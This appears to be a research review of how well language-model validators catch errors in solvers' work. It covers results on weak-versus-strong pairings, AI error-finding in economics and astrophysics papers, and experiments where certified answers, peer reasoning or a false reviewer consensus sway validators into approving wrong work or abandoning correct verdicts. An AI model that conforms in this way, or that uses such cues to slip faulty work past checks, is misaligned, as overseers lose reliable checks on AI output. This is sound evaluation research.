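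Zhou and colleagues argue that weak solvers make obvious mistakes, such as contradicting themselves, slipping in simple arithmetic or never reaching an answer. A strong solver is more likely to miss a case early on and then reason consistently from there, so its solution is coherent but the result is wrong. When they had GPT-4.1-mini look for surface errors in a large sample of wrong solutions, it found fewer in those from stronger solvers. This analysis relies on a model's judgment, but it looked for contradictions and basic slips, which models catch most readily.

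Hard2Verify shows the same effect with stronger models and human labels for each step. The table gives the percentage of each solver's wrong steps that each of three validators caught.

| Validator | Claude Sonnet 4's errors | Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors | GPT-5's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.8 | 24.9 | 25.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.5 | 74.6 | 78.4 |
| GPT-5 | 80.5 | 74.0 | 79.4 |

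All three validators did best on the errors of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three solvers. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did only slightly better on those errors than on the other solvers', but Claude Sonnet 4 caught most of its own errors and only a quarter of the others'. Pipelines often save money by using a cheap model to validate an expensive one, and these results suggest that this is the pairing that lets most errors through.

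Better solvers also make fewer mistakes, which may or may not offset the lower catch rate. Suppose a weak solver is wrong 40% of the time and the validator catches 68% of its errors. Then 12.8% of all its outputs are faulty and accepted. If a stronger solver is wrong only 15% of the time but the validator catches 17% of its errors, 12.5% of its outputs are faulty and accepted. In this example, the upgrade mostly removes errors the validator was already catching. Zhou and colleagues observed something close to this on 181 fairly easy math problems. Before any check, Gemma2-27B was right 10.3 percentage points more often than Gemma2-9B. Among the solutions GPT-4o accepted, the gap was 2.5 points.

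Zhou and colleagues measured a problem's difficulty by how often their 15 models solved it. On harder problems, validators accepted fewer of the correct solutions, while the share of wrong solutions they caught showed no clear trend. Validators often worked out their own answer and compared it with the solver's. When a problem was hard, their answer was wrong more often, so they rejected more correct solutions. On hard problems, 39.1% of GPT-4o's rejections of correct solutions contained a wrong answer of its own.

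This seems to conflict with Hard2Verify, where weak validators accepted nearly every correct step on some of the hardest problems available. The difference is probably that most Hard2Verify problems ask for proofs. A validator that works by comparing answers has nothing to compare in a proof, so it has no obvious reason to reject one, sound or not. If so, validators' errors will mainly be false alarms on hard problems with short answers and false acceptances on hard proofs.

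A stronger validator helped only in some conditions. On math problems of medium difficulty, balanced accuracy rose almost linearly with the validator's own ability to solve problems, but on hard math problems it leveled off at around 65%. With strong solvers, GPT-4o improved the accepted work only a little, and hardly more than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B did. Zhou and colleagues conclude that larger validators alone can't overcome the problem, which seems right for the models they tested. But on Hard2Verify, GPT-5 caught about three times as many of the strong solvers' wrong steps as Claude Sonnet 4 did, so the limit they found was not permanent.

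These results may not apply to other kinds of work. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), a study of 37 models, found that logical and mathematical problems are easier to check than questions that require recalling facts. A validator can redo a calculation from the information given, but it can't work out a date or a case citation it never learned.

### Whether checking is easier than solving

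Anyone who adds a validator to a pipeline assumes that checking work is easier than producing it. This is true in some fields. For example, multiplying two primes to confirm a factorization is easy, but finding them can be very hard. Researchers disagree about whether it is true for language models.

Pandit and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 check their own solutions. On all but a few problems, the models labelled a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. Pooled over all problems, the published rates imply that GPT-5 wrote 63% of its steps correctly and labelled 90% correctly. The figures were 61% and 86% for Gemini, and 53% and 80% for Claude. Pandit and colleagues suggest this means a validator may not need to be as powerful as the solver.

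*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, reports by contrast that models were often less accurate at checking solutions than at solving the same tasks. The tasks covered multiple-choice reasoning, program writing and multi-step problems. The models were better at accepting correct solutions than at rejecting wrong ones, and they overlooked small errors in solutions that were otherwise right. Explicit judging criteria improved their accuracy.

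The two results are compatible because the comparison depends heavily on how often the solver is right. A validator that accepts everything has the same accuracy as the solver, and one that catches more errors than it raises false alarms has higher accuracy. Llama-3.3-70B caught a tenth of the wrong steps in Hard2Verify but labelled 61.4% of all steps correctly, while the three solvers, all much stronger models, together wrote 58.1% of them correctly. By this measure, checking was easier for Llama than solving was for the stronger models.

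Whether checking looks easier than solving also depends on how much of the work is faulty, even when the validator stays the same. For the example validator, which accepts 96% of correct work and catches 25% of errors, checking looks easier when 30% of the work is faulty and harder when 7.5% is. Hard2Verify uses problems that solvers often fail, which favors checking. On tasks that models usually solve, the same validators could easily appear worse at checking than at solving.

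How many errors get through also depends on the kind of error. The ICLR paper's finding about small errors concerns solutions that are almost right, with one local fault. Faulty solutions in Hard2Verify average nearly five wrong steps each, which gives a validator several chances to notice a problem.

A more useful comparison would test whether a model that can solve a problem also rejects wrong solutions to it. Zhou and colleagues cite work by Krumdick and colleagues, who found that a judge performs quite differently depending on whether it can answer the question itself. Zhou and colleagues also found that validators write out a solution for comparison, which is consistent with that result. If a validator checks by solving, checking can't be much easier than solving. To make it easier, the validator would need another method, such as testing a claim on small cases or looking for a counterexample.

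The evidence doesn't support relying on a weak validator to check a strong solver. The strongest evidence against it comes from Pandit and colleagues, who found that Claude Sonnet 4 labelled 80% of its own steps correctly but caught only a quarter of the errors that GPT-5 and Gemini made. Their figures do support a second check by a model of similar strength, which catches many of the errors in a first attempt.

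*The Verification Horizon*, from June 2026, makes a related claim about coding agents, but in a different sense. It argues that complex programs are no longer difficult to produce and that checking them reliably is now the harder problem, because any check is a stand-in for what the user wanted and can't capture it fully. Unlike an olympiad proof, which is either valid or not, a program can pass every test and still do something nobody asked for, and getting better at finding false steps would not fix that.

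### Finding errors in research papers in 2026

The Hard2Verify scores come from models that were current in October 2025, and error detection has improved a great deal since then. The clearest evidence comes from economics. Between January and April 2026, a project had AI write 1,000 papers evaluating public policies, more than anyone could afford to have experts review. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2026), Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, who work on the project, measured whether AI validators could review the papers instead.

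The study first developed a codebook of the errors that research papers can contain, CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects). It then tested 80 validator configurations on papers with known errors and measured recall, the share of those errors that each configuration caught. In early 2025, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had a recall of about 30%. By February 2026, the best models missed about one error in six. In July 2026, OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol reached 99% recall. The lowest cost of reaching 50% recall fell by a factor of about 90 within a year.

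Validators have improved. One that still missed as many errors as GPT-4.1 did on Hard2Verify could not reach 99% on a similar test. But the 99% applies to papers with a single known error each. Controlling how many errors a paper contains usually means planting them, which tends to raise the catch rate. Recall fell when Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott tested 18 configurations on papers with two errors. A validator may stop looking after it finds one serious problem, though the drop could have other causes.

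Real papers rarely have just one problem. *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026) quotes a report in *The Economist* that Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott ran an AI validator on their 1,000 AI-written papers. The validator found errors in every paper and at least one severe error in 842. So the papers that most need checking are unlike the ones on which the 99% was measured. This difference may not matter much for an accept-or-reject decision, since finding one severe error is enough to reject a paper. It matters more if the validator's list of errors goes back to the solver for repair.

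A high recall should be read alongside the same model's precision, the share of reported errors that are real. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision by having an expert decide which findings were valid, but they used an earlier model, Codex 5.5, which had the highest recall when they chose it. The 99% recall therefore has no precision figure from the same model, and the count of 842 papers is only as reliable as the validator's findings. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott also found that validators' confidence scores were too unreliable to use for deciding which papers could skip human review.

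The codebook also limits the result because a validator that knows which types of error to look for has an easier task than one that has to notice an unfamiliar kind of flaw. In the first half of 2026, the economist Alexis Akira Toda tested Gemini, Refine, Claude and ChatGPT on the harder task. He gave them four published papers in economic theory, each with an error he had helped identify or correct. Marginal Revolution's *How well does current AI find errors in economics papers?* (2026) quotes his summary. ChatGPT Pro did best and sometimes constructed counterexamples and corrected proofs, but no model located a true error without substantial human guidance.

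Four papers are too few to estimate a catch rate, and Toda's tests predate Codex 5.6 Sol. Some of the models may also have seen the published corrections in training, which would make their failures more striking. Toda's papers differ from the CRED papers in the way one would expect to matter most, because their errors were natural flaws in the logic of a proof that expert referees had already missed. These errors are more like the gaps that Seed-OSS-36B approved in the olympiad proofs than like a misreported statistic.

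As validators become more sensitive, people spend more time on false alarms. *The Economist* also had the firm Refine check 100 papers from leading economics journals, using several AI models and a human reviewer for serious errors. According to the passage that Cowen quotes, Refine flagged 4,158 issues, or about 42 per paper, but only one paper in ten had a grave error. Anyone given the full list for a paper would have to read dozens of minor points to learn whether there was a major one.

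Many of the reported errors may not be errors. Durrett (2026), in *In defense of astrophysics*, examines a widely shared claim that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. The project screened about 50,000 papers for things like plagiarism and retractions, but the 872 errors came from a closer reading of only 659. Durrett's colleague Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist, looked at a few of the reported errors in papers he knew. One paper said its simulations matched observations of how the chemical makeup of galaxies changes over time, which Claude called a major error. Torrey thought the wording was perhaps generous but that the evidence supported it, and that Claude's proposed correction relied on a calibration that astronomers generally avoid using alone.

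Torrey checked too few cases to give a false-alarm rate, and he chose papers he already knew. Still, Durrett reports that experts quickly recognized many of the supposed errors as AI mistakes, so the exercise made work for the people whose work it was meant to reduce. In a pipeline with no expert at the end, the solver would receive the same objections and might change correct work to satisfy them.

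## Testing whether the validator checks the argument or only the answer

A catch rate doesn't show how a validator caught the errors. The validator may have found a false step, or it may have recognized that the final answer was wrong and inferred that some step must be false. To tell which happened, researchers can keep the trace the same and change only the prompt's information about the answer. If the validator checks the argument, its verdict on the steps should stay the same.

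For example, telling a validator that 67 is the correct answer should not change its verdict on Trace B, because the trace still contains two errors that cancel out. A harsher test is to state falsely in the prompt that Trace A's answer, 83, is correct. A validator that checks the argument should still flag the double counting.

*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) categorizes math solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Trace B fits its category of numerical coincidence. In some other solutions, the error doesn't affect the final answer, as when a model finds x = −5 instead of 5 but the problem only requires |x|. In others, the correct value simply appears after confused steps.

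### 237 physics solutions

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues ran this test on physics problems in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026). They selected 79 text-only physics questions that have an exact answer and require several steps of reasoning from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions from many fields. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved every question in numbered steps, which gave 237 traces in which every error was made by the model that wrote the trace.

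Each trace has one label for its final answer and another for its first false step. A step counts as false if it makes an untrue claim about the problem, the physics or math, or the trace's own earlier reasoning. Unlike the Hard2Verify annotators, these annotators did not count a missing justification as an error. They did not count trying an approach and dropping it as an error either, but they did count any false claim made along the way, even if the solver later corrected it. In the final labels, 130 traces have a correct answer and no false step, 83 have a wrong answer, and 24 have a correct answer and a false step. Trace B would belong in the last group.

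Eight validators, ranging from Qwen3-32B to Claude Fable 5, read the traces. For each one they reported whether it contained an error, which step was the first false one, and a one-sentence reason. They did this under four conditions:

- No answer: the validator saw only the problem and the trace.
- Unverified answer: the prompt added the correct answer, but called it a proposal that might be wrong and told the validator not to assume it was right.
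- Certified answer: the prompt gave the same answer as known to be correct, and warned that a solution can reach it and still contain a false step.
- Revision: the validator saw its own no-answer verdict again, then learned the certified answer and could change its mind.

Models often change a verdict just because someone asks again. A control condition therefore invited the validators to reconsider without showing them the answer.

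### What the validators gained from knowing the answer

The table gives averages over the eight validators, in percent. The last column covers only the 107 traces that contain an error. The bottom row gives the results for a rule that rejects a trace if its final answer differs from the certified one.

| What the validator saw | Balanced accuracy | First false step named |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | 63.7 | 26.1 |
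| Unverified answer | 71.2 | 29.1 |
| Certified answer | 79.6 | 37.9 |
| Certified answer after a first verdict | 78.3 | 41.8 |
| Rule that only compares answers | 88.8 | 0 |

When given a certified answer, the validators caught 83.6% of faulty traces, up from 61.9%, and accepted 75.7% of clean ones, up from 65.5%. On their own, these figures suggest that the answer made the validators much better at checking physics.

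Almost all of the extra catches came from the 83 traces with wrong answers, where the certified answer raised the catch rate by 29.9 percentage points. On the 24 traces with a correct answer and a false step, the catch rate changed by −8.3 points, with a 95% interval from −19.6 to +3.0. This result is no evidence of a gain, and it doesn't establish a decline. The published rates imply that the validators caught about 52% of these 24 traces without the answer and 44% with it.

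A validator needs little physics to catch wrong-answer traces once it has the certified answer. Without that answer, Qwen3-32B's balanced accuracy was 52.8%, barely better than guessing, while Fable 5's was 84.4%. With it, Qwen3-32B caught 96.2% of the wrong-answer traces and Fable 5 caught 98.8%.

The rule that only compares answers catches all 83 wrong-answer traces, misses the other 24 flawed traces and raises no false alarms. This gives it a catch rate of 77.6% (83 out of 107) and a balanced accuracy of 88.8%. It beats the average validator with a certified answer by nine points without reading any of the steps. Even a validator that scores 85% on a test like this does worse than comparing answers, which takes one line of code.

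Among the 154 traces with correct answers, where the rule is no better than guessing, the validators' balanced accuracy was 58.6% without the answer and 59.7% with it. When given the answer, they approved these traces more often, whether the reasoning was sound or flawed.

The revision condition shows the same pattern within single traces. When validators learned the answer after approving a trace, they rejected 93.8% of the wrong-answer traces but only 18.0% of those with a correct answer and a false step. Compared with the control, revealing the answer also made them withdraw more objections, by 41.4 points on clean traces, where withdrawing was right, and by 18.9 points on correct-answer traces with a false step, where the first verdict had been right. Gemini 3.1 Pro distinguished between these two kinds of trace fairly well, while Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B withdrew their objections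 about equally often on both.

### Detecting an error and locating it

Localization improved less than detection, from 26.1% of faulty traces without the answer to 37.9% with it. Much of that gain came from rejecting more faulty traces. Dividing the average localization rate by the average detection rate suggests that validators named the right step in about 42% of the faulty traces they rejected without the answer and about 45% of those they rejected with it.

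Including the answer also led validators to flag later steps in the trace. They flagged a step after the first false one in 34.7% of faulty traces, up from 20.9%, and a step before it in 11.0%, down from 14.7%. The validators may have started from the wrong result and worked backwards until they found a step to flag, but the experiment can't confirm this.

Some of the low localization scores reflect disputed labels, since either of two neighboring steps could often be considered the first error. On 19 traces where all label sources gave the same step, localization rose from 38.2% to 63.2%. Knowing the answer seems to help validators find the clearer errors.

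### Changing the certified answer

These comparisons are limited because wrong-answer and correct-answer traces differ in other ways, and their errors may not be equally easy to see. Yeadon and colleagues therefore ran a paired experiment with seven of the validators. They kept each trace the same and changed only the answer that the prompt certified.

For 82 traces with a wrong answer, the validators were told that the trace's own answer was correct (for example, that 83 is correct for Trace A). They flagged these traces 65.9 percentage points less often than when they were given the true answer (95% interval 60.2 to 71.1). Part of that drop comes from losing the true answer as a clue. But they also flagged the traces 38.9 points less often than when they were given no answer, so the false information made them approve errors they would otherwise have caught.

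The validators had already located some of those errors when they weren't given the answer, naming the exact first false step in 177 cases. They approved the trace in only 2 of these cases (1.1%) when the prompt certified the true answer, but in 98 (55.4%) when it certified the trace's own wrong answer.

The researchers also ran the experiment in reverse. For 50 clean traces, they presented as the certified answer a wrong one that another solver had given to the same question. Flagging rose by 58.0 points (95% interval 45.1 to 69.9). In 199 cases, a validator that had approved the trace when given the true answer now rejected it, and in 165 of them (82.9%) it placed the error at a step before the conclusion. According to the labels, those steps contained no error, and the validator could have reported that only the conclusion disagreed with the certified answer.

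The second column of the table gives each validator's balanced accuracy with no answer, in percent. The other columns give changes in percentage points relative to the true certificate.

| Validator | Balanced accuracy, no answer | Flagging of wrong-answer traces when their own answer is certified | Flagging of clean traces when a wrong answer is certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 52.5 | −19.5 | +20.8 |
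| Qwen3-32B | 52.8 | −56.1 | +45.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 54.0 | −74.4 | +72.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 59.5 | −81.5 | +66.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 63.2 | −79.3 | +72.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.5 | −72.0 | +63.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 84.4 | −78.7 | +65.8 |

Validators that were good at checking physics were still misled when told that a trace's wrong answer was correct. Fable 5 flagged 83.3% of the wrong-answer traces when given no answer, but only 19.2% when told that the trace's answer was correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 84.1% to 26.8%. Both final rates were lower than the 36.6% that Qwen2.5-72B flagged with no answer, which was the lowest rate of the seven models in that condition. DeepSeek V4-Flash's rate changed least, but only because it flags nearly everything, including 94.5% of all traces when given no answer.

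Yeadon and colleagues chose the three main comparisons before they ran the experiment. They added the counts of lost diagnoses and of blamed steps after seeing the results, so those two figures deserve a little more caution.

### Related tests in marking, math and factual questions

In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had earlier found a similar effect when models marked physics answers. Five models marked GPT-3.5's answers to 1,151 school and textbook questions. The average error of their combined marks was 12.7% of the available marks with no reference solution, 8.3% with a correct one and 31.6% with a deliberately false one. For five multi-mark questions, all five models gave zero to an answer that people had given full marks. This is weaker evidence than the paired experiment because the prompt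 told the models to mark strictly against the solution supplied, whereas the prompt in the paired experiment told them to do more than check whether the answer matched.

Validators can depend on the answer even when nobody gives them one. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, made small edits to 720 correct math solutions and asked three validators to judge the reasoning. The table shows the percentage of solutions each validator accepted.

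| Edit to the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | R1-distill (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 98 | 90 |
| One number changed in the middle | 93 | 98 | 92 |
| Only the final answer changed | 18 | 34 | 71 |
| Answer changed wherever it appears | 25 | 54 | 62 |

Changing a number in the middle had no measurable effect, but this is weak evidence against the validators because the solutions were mostly very long and nobody checked by hand whether the altered number mattered to the later steps. The last two rows avoid this problem. DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen3.6-35B accepted solutions more often when the answer was changed everywhere than when it was changed only at the end, even though changing it everywhere damages more of the solution. Both seem to have checked mainly whether the ending agreed with what came before it. R1-distill did not show this pattern, but it accepted most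 of the wrong answers.

None of the three is a frontier model. Taşaltı and colleagues also describe 2026 work by Sun and colleagues, in which frontier judges evaluated a set of solutions with valid answers but invalid reasoning and rated up to half of them flawless.

Validators do not always defer to the answer in the prompt. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the reference answers to factual questions with false ones and told 13 models to grade strictly against the reference. On one set of science questions, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, largely because it kept relying on what it knew, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. A model seems to resist a false reference when it is confident of a different answer, which is less likely on a very hard physics question than on a well-known fact. GPT-5 was correct to follow the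 reference in that test, but the same behavior would be a weakness in a validator that receives a false certificate.

### How far the objections go

Yeadon and colleagues acknowledge that it is rational to trust a reliable certificate that the answer is correct. About 45% of their traces contain an error, but only 16% of those with a correct answer do. Validators also raised many false alarms when they did not have the answer. The published averages imply that only about one in five of their objections to correct-answer traces was right, so a validator that learns the answer is correct is often right to withdraw its objection.

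Good reference answers are also useful in practice. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) found in *No Free Labels* that the small model Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with human graders more often when it had high-quality references than the stronger GPT-4o did with synthetic ones. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), graders who relied only on references wrongly passed 5 of 624 answers and wrongly failed 66. If only the answer matters, a match with a good reference is strong evidence that the answer is correct.

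A validator that follows the certificate can't provide a second opinion on the reasoning. The program could compare the answers itself, and treating the validator's approval as further evidence would count the certificate twice.

Certificates are also less reliable than they look. Yeadon and colleagues reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and judged the official answer to 16 of them incorrect or unphysical. They kept 79 questions for their experiment and used corrected answers for 14 of those throughout. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited the whole benchmark in *HLE-Verified*. They approved 668 of the 2,500 items as they stood, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many of the revisions were to the question or the worked solution rather than the answer, but 80% of the defects they recorded in physics answers were simply incorrect answers. A solver that repeats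 a wrong official answer unintentionally creates the same situation as the false certificate.

Another objection is that most of the errors in the 24 correct-answer traces were unimportant. Eight were in an approach that the solver abandoned or a claim that it later repaired, seven were in side remarks, and seven were in calculations that did not affect the result. The argument depended on the error in only two traces. In one, the solver was asked whether fitting a mute raises or lowers a violin's resonance frequency. It correctly answered "down", but for the wrong reason, that the amplitude decreases. In the other, the solver assumed that two quantities were equal when they are about 11.79 and 11.85. The question asked how many such values lie below 14, so the count was still right.

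This objection is strong if the user wants only the answer, and two traces are too few to estimate anything. It is weaker when other agents reuse the steps. In one of the seven calculations, the solver included the same mistaken factor, equal to 1 or −1, in two places, so it canceled in the final product, much as the errors in Trace B do. An agent that reused only one of those two parts could get the wrong sign. The certified answer also did not raise the average catch rate in any of the four groups.

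The labels are a more serious weakness. Physicists annotated 174 of the 237 traces, and Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 annotated all 237 through a structured debate. The lead author then settled the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. On the traces that both sides annotated, they agreed on whether the answer was correct in 95.6% of cases and on whether there was any error in 79.3%. When both named a faulty step, they chose the same one only 51.4% of the time. The lead author's decision set the label for 42 traces, including 16 of the 24. The correct answers were also available during labelling, which may have caused subtle errors to be missed in traces with correct answers, the same bias that the experiment was meant to detect in the validators.

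These problems weaken both the result on the 24 traces and the localization scores, but they hardly affect the paired experiment. That experiment compares the validator's verdicts on the same trace under two certificates, and editing the prompt doesn't change whether the trace's reasoning is sound. Even if a supposedly clean trace contains an error that everyone overlooked, the validator should give the same verdict on its steps both times.

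### When an earlier agent has marked the answer as verified

None of these experiments tested a pipeline in which one agent marks an answer as verified and passes it to another, so the advice here is an inference. Such a mark serves the same purpose as the certificate in the paired experiment, which is to label the answer as known to be right. The mark might influence the validator less because it comes from another agent, or more if several agents agree.

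The risk is greatest when the mark depends on the solver's own work. Suppose an earlier agent repeats the method in Trace A, also gets 83, and marks the answer as verified. The validator may then catch fewer errors than it would have without the mark. If it approves the wrong answer, the pipeline has two approvals that rest on the same mistake.

A safer design would remove the mark before the validator reads the trace, and have ordinary code compare the answers. After recording a first verdict, the validator could see the answer and revise its verdict, because validators located errors best in the condition that let them revise. The program should keep the first verdict, since validators withdrew some correct objections after seeing the answer.

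Rewording the label is unlikely to stop the answer from influencing the validator. The certified-answer prompt already included a warning that a correct answer can hide a false step, and an answer labeled unverified still produced nearly half of the certified answer's gain in balanced accuracy. The unverified answer was always correct, so we don't know how much harm a wrong answer with the same label would do.

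The paired experiment is also easy to repeat on stored traces. An operator can swap the certified answer, keep everything else the same and count how many verdicts change. A validator that passes this test may still compare the trace with its own answer. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that this made grading less accurate when the judge's answer was wrong.

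## Testing whether another agent's reasoning sways the validator

A validator in a pipeline usually reads the solver's argument along with the answer, and sometimes another reviewer's verdict and reasons. To measure how much either text sways the validator, an operator can run the validator on each labelled item with and without that text and compare the verdicts.

After a validator reads another agent's reasoning, each of its verdicts can stay right, stay wrong, change from right to wrong, or change from wrong to right. Suppose a validator working alone judges 80 of 100 items correctly. After reading a peer's reasoning, it corrects 6 of its 20 mistakes but reverses 8 of its 80 correct verdicts. Its accuracy falls only from 80% to 78%, although 14 verdicts changed. The rates of change matter as well as the counts, because a validator that starts out mostly right has more correct verdicts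 to lose. In this example, the losses outnumber the gains, but the validator reversed only 10% of its correct verdicts and corrected 30% of its mistakes.

As in Yeadon and colleagues' physics experiment, the test needs a control run that asks again without the new information, which here is the peer's message. This is harder when the peer is the solver, because removing its message may also remove the error. Trace B, for example, reaches the correct answer of 67 through two errors that cancel, so a validator that sees only the answer has no error to reject. The operator can instead give the validator the false claim that there are 34 multiples of 3 up to 100, and compare its verdict on that claim with its verdict on the whole trace.

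### Debates among three small models

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, counted such switches in debates among GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They formed ten groups of three agents, some with three copies of one model and others mixed. Each agent first answered a question alone. In each of two further rounds, it read the other agents' latest answers and reasoning, then updated its own answer. The researchers compared each group's majority vote before and after the debate to measure the debate's effect. They used 100 questions each from CommonSenseQA (everyday knowledge), MMLU (57 subjects) and GSM8K (grade-school math), repeated over five random seeds.

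The vote got worse in 21 of the 30 combinations of group and benchmark, including all ten on CommonSenseQA, though many of the changes were small enough to be chance. The largest loss was on MMLU, where a group of one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40.0% to 28.0%, well outside the sampling noise. The largest gain, which is less certain, was also on MMLU, where a group with one agent of each kind rose from 57.8% to 63.4%. Even after the gain, that group was 19 points below GPT-4o-mini working alone (82.6%).

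Among the agents that changed their answers, more went from right to wrong than from wrong to right, and the problem grew in the second round. Agents were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent agreed with it. Wynn and colleagues read this as a sign of social influence, which is plausible, but a sensible agent would also doubt itself more when no other agent agreed. Questions that only one agent answers correctly are probably also harder.

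The debate prompt presented the other agents' reasoning "as additional advice" and asked for an updated answer. That wording invites switching more than a validator's usual instruction to look for faults, so the results may overstate how easily the same models would be swayed as validators. But the phrase doesn't fully explain the switching. Wynn and colleagues also tried a prompt that omitted it and told the agents to maximize their points, with one point for every correct answer. Switches from right to wrong did not fall significantly, and in many cases they became more common. Both prompts still asked for an updated answer, and neither separates the peers' influence from the effect of asking again.

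### A consensus that exists only in the prompt

The models in those debates date from 2023 and 2024. In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Shehata and Li (2026) tested three much stronger ones: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model worked alone but was told in its prompt that a team of named reviewers would check its output and, in some conditions, that the reviewers had already agreed on an answer.

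The task was to find an identifier by following three linked facts through a log padded with about 500 tokens of distracting entries. Near the start, the prompt also gave a wrong identifier as an unverified first guess. Shehata and Li placed the task inside texts from three benchmarks, 100 from each, but did not score the benchmarks' own problems. The SWE-bench results below therefore measure log reading within software text, not programming skill.

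The prompt contained the wrong identifier in every condition. When the prompt mentioned no reviewers, the models adopted it in at most 2% of trials. The table gives the percentage of trials with the correct answer. A single reviewer expressed no view, while groups of two or more supposedly agreed on the wrong identifier.

| Model and background text | No reviewers | One reviewer, no view given | Two reviewers, both wrong | Five reviewers, all wrong |
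|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, SWE-bench | 100 | 97 | 23 | 37 |
| GPT-5.4, GAIA | 100 | 96 | 43 | 53 |
| GPT-5.4, Multi-Challenge | 98 | 25 | 9 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, SWE-bench | 100 | 100 | 83 | 95 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GAIA | 97 | 95 | 59 | 76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Multi-Challenge | 87 | 83 | 59 | 76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Multi-Challenge | 52 | 51 | 50 | 51 |

When two reviewers agreed, GPT-5.4 adopted the wrong identifier in 74% of the SWE-bench trials. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never adopted it, and was right every time on the other two backgrounds, which the table omits. Its Multi-Challenge results are more informative because its performance could have dropped there but didn't.

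GPT-5.4's fall to 25% on Multi-Challenge needs a different explanation, because the single reviewer had endorsed nothing and the model adopted the wrong identifier in only 7% of those trials. In about two-thirds of them, it neither gave the correct identifier nor adopted the wrong one. Shehata and Li call this disengagement, and an accuracy score alone would not distinguish it from giving in to the group.

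Shehata and Li argue that a live peer's message also reaches a model as text, so a consensus declared in the prompt has the same form as a real one. They are right about the format, but real reviewers give reasons, sometimes disagree and are sometimes right. The group in this experiment gave no reasons and was always wrong, so a model that ignored every peer would have scored perfectly. Claude's result shows that it resisted a false consensus, but not whether it would accept a valid correction.

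The order in which the prompt listed the two reviewers mattered in some cases. On the GAIA texts, GPT-5.4 was right in 37% of trials when Claude came first and in 61% when GPT came first. Moving a reviewer had almost no effect on average, because whether accuracy rose or fell depended on which model came first.

Shehata and Li also propose a formula for the decline:

S = S₀ · e^(−(H/γ)·L)

Here S is the probability that the model keeps to its own derivation, S₀ is that probability without peers, H is the difficulty of the task and γ is the model's resistance to pressure. L adds up the pressure from each reviewer, weighted by its position, its authority and whether it belongs to the same model family. The formula uses an exponential because it is simple, and the weights have not yet been estimated by fitting it to all the data. Accuracy was usually lowest with two reviewers and somewhat higher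 with five, perhaps because the mix of reviewers changed as well as the number. An operator therefore can't use the formula to work out how many reviewers are safe.

### AI adjudicators and AI reviews

Reviewing research papers is a more realistic test, because the peers' messages are real reviews. In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Mueller (2026) had up to eight models from different families review 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences, and followed them through rebuttal, discussion and a final decision. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026), after the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to human reviewers' ratings. This suggests that the models adjusted to each other more than to the papers' merits.

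In a separate experiment, nine AI adjudicators used reviews to decide whether to accept papers. All nine recommended accepting one paper that its conference had rejected after they read AI-written reviews, but a majority agreed with the conference when they read the original human reviews instead. Newsroom America reports that all nine opposed the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions when they had AI reviews and on 5.8% when they had human ones.

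This comes close to the with-and-without test, since the papers and adjudicators stay the same while the reviews change. But the comparison favors the human reviews, because the conferences had those same reviews when they made their decisions. Adjudicators who read them were therefore more likely to reach the same decisions, whatever the quality of the reviews. The figures also don't show what the adjudicators would have decided from the papers alone.

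A conference decision is also not a reliable standard of truth. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found that AI reviews of journal articles were better than reviews by well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. If the same holds for conference papers, some of the adjudicators that sided with AI reviews over the conference may have been right. The unanimous recommendation shows that the reviews can change a decision, but we would need independent evidence about the paper to call the recommendation a mistake.

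Mueller tested six ways to make the panel more independent, including using more varied models, pointing out weaknesses the reviews had missed, and discouraging conformity. None both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's scores. The reviewers shared some errors from the start, and a prompt that discourages conformity can't be expected to remove those.

### Describing success before judging the work

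Validators can approve too much even when they never read what the solver wrote. In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) introduced the term "agreement bias" for this tendency in models that judge web, computer-use and robotics agents. The validator saw the task, a series of screenshots and the agent's actions, but none of the agent's text. The researchers scored its verdicts on about 1,300 web and computer tasks against scripts that check whether the agent completed each task.

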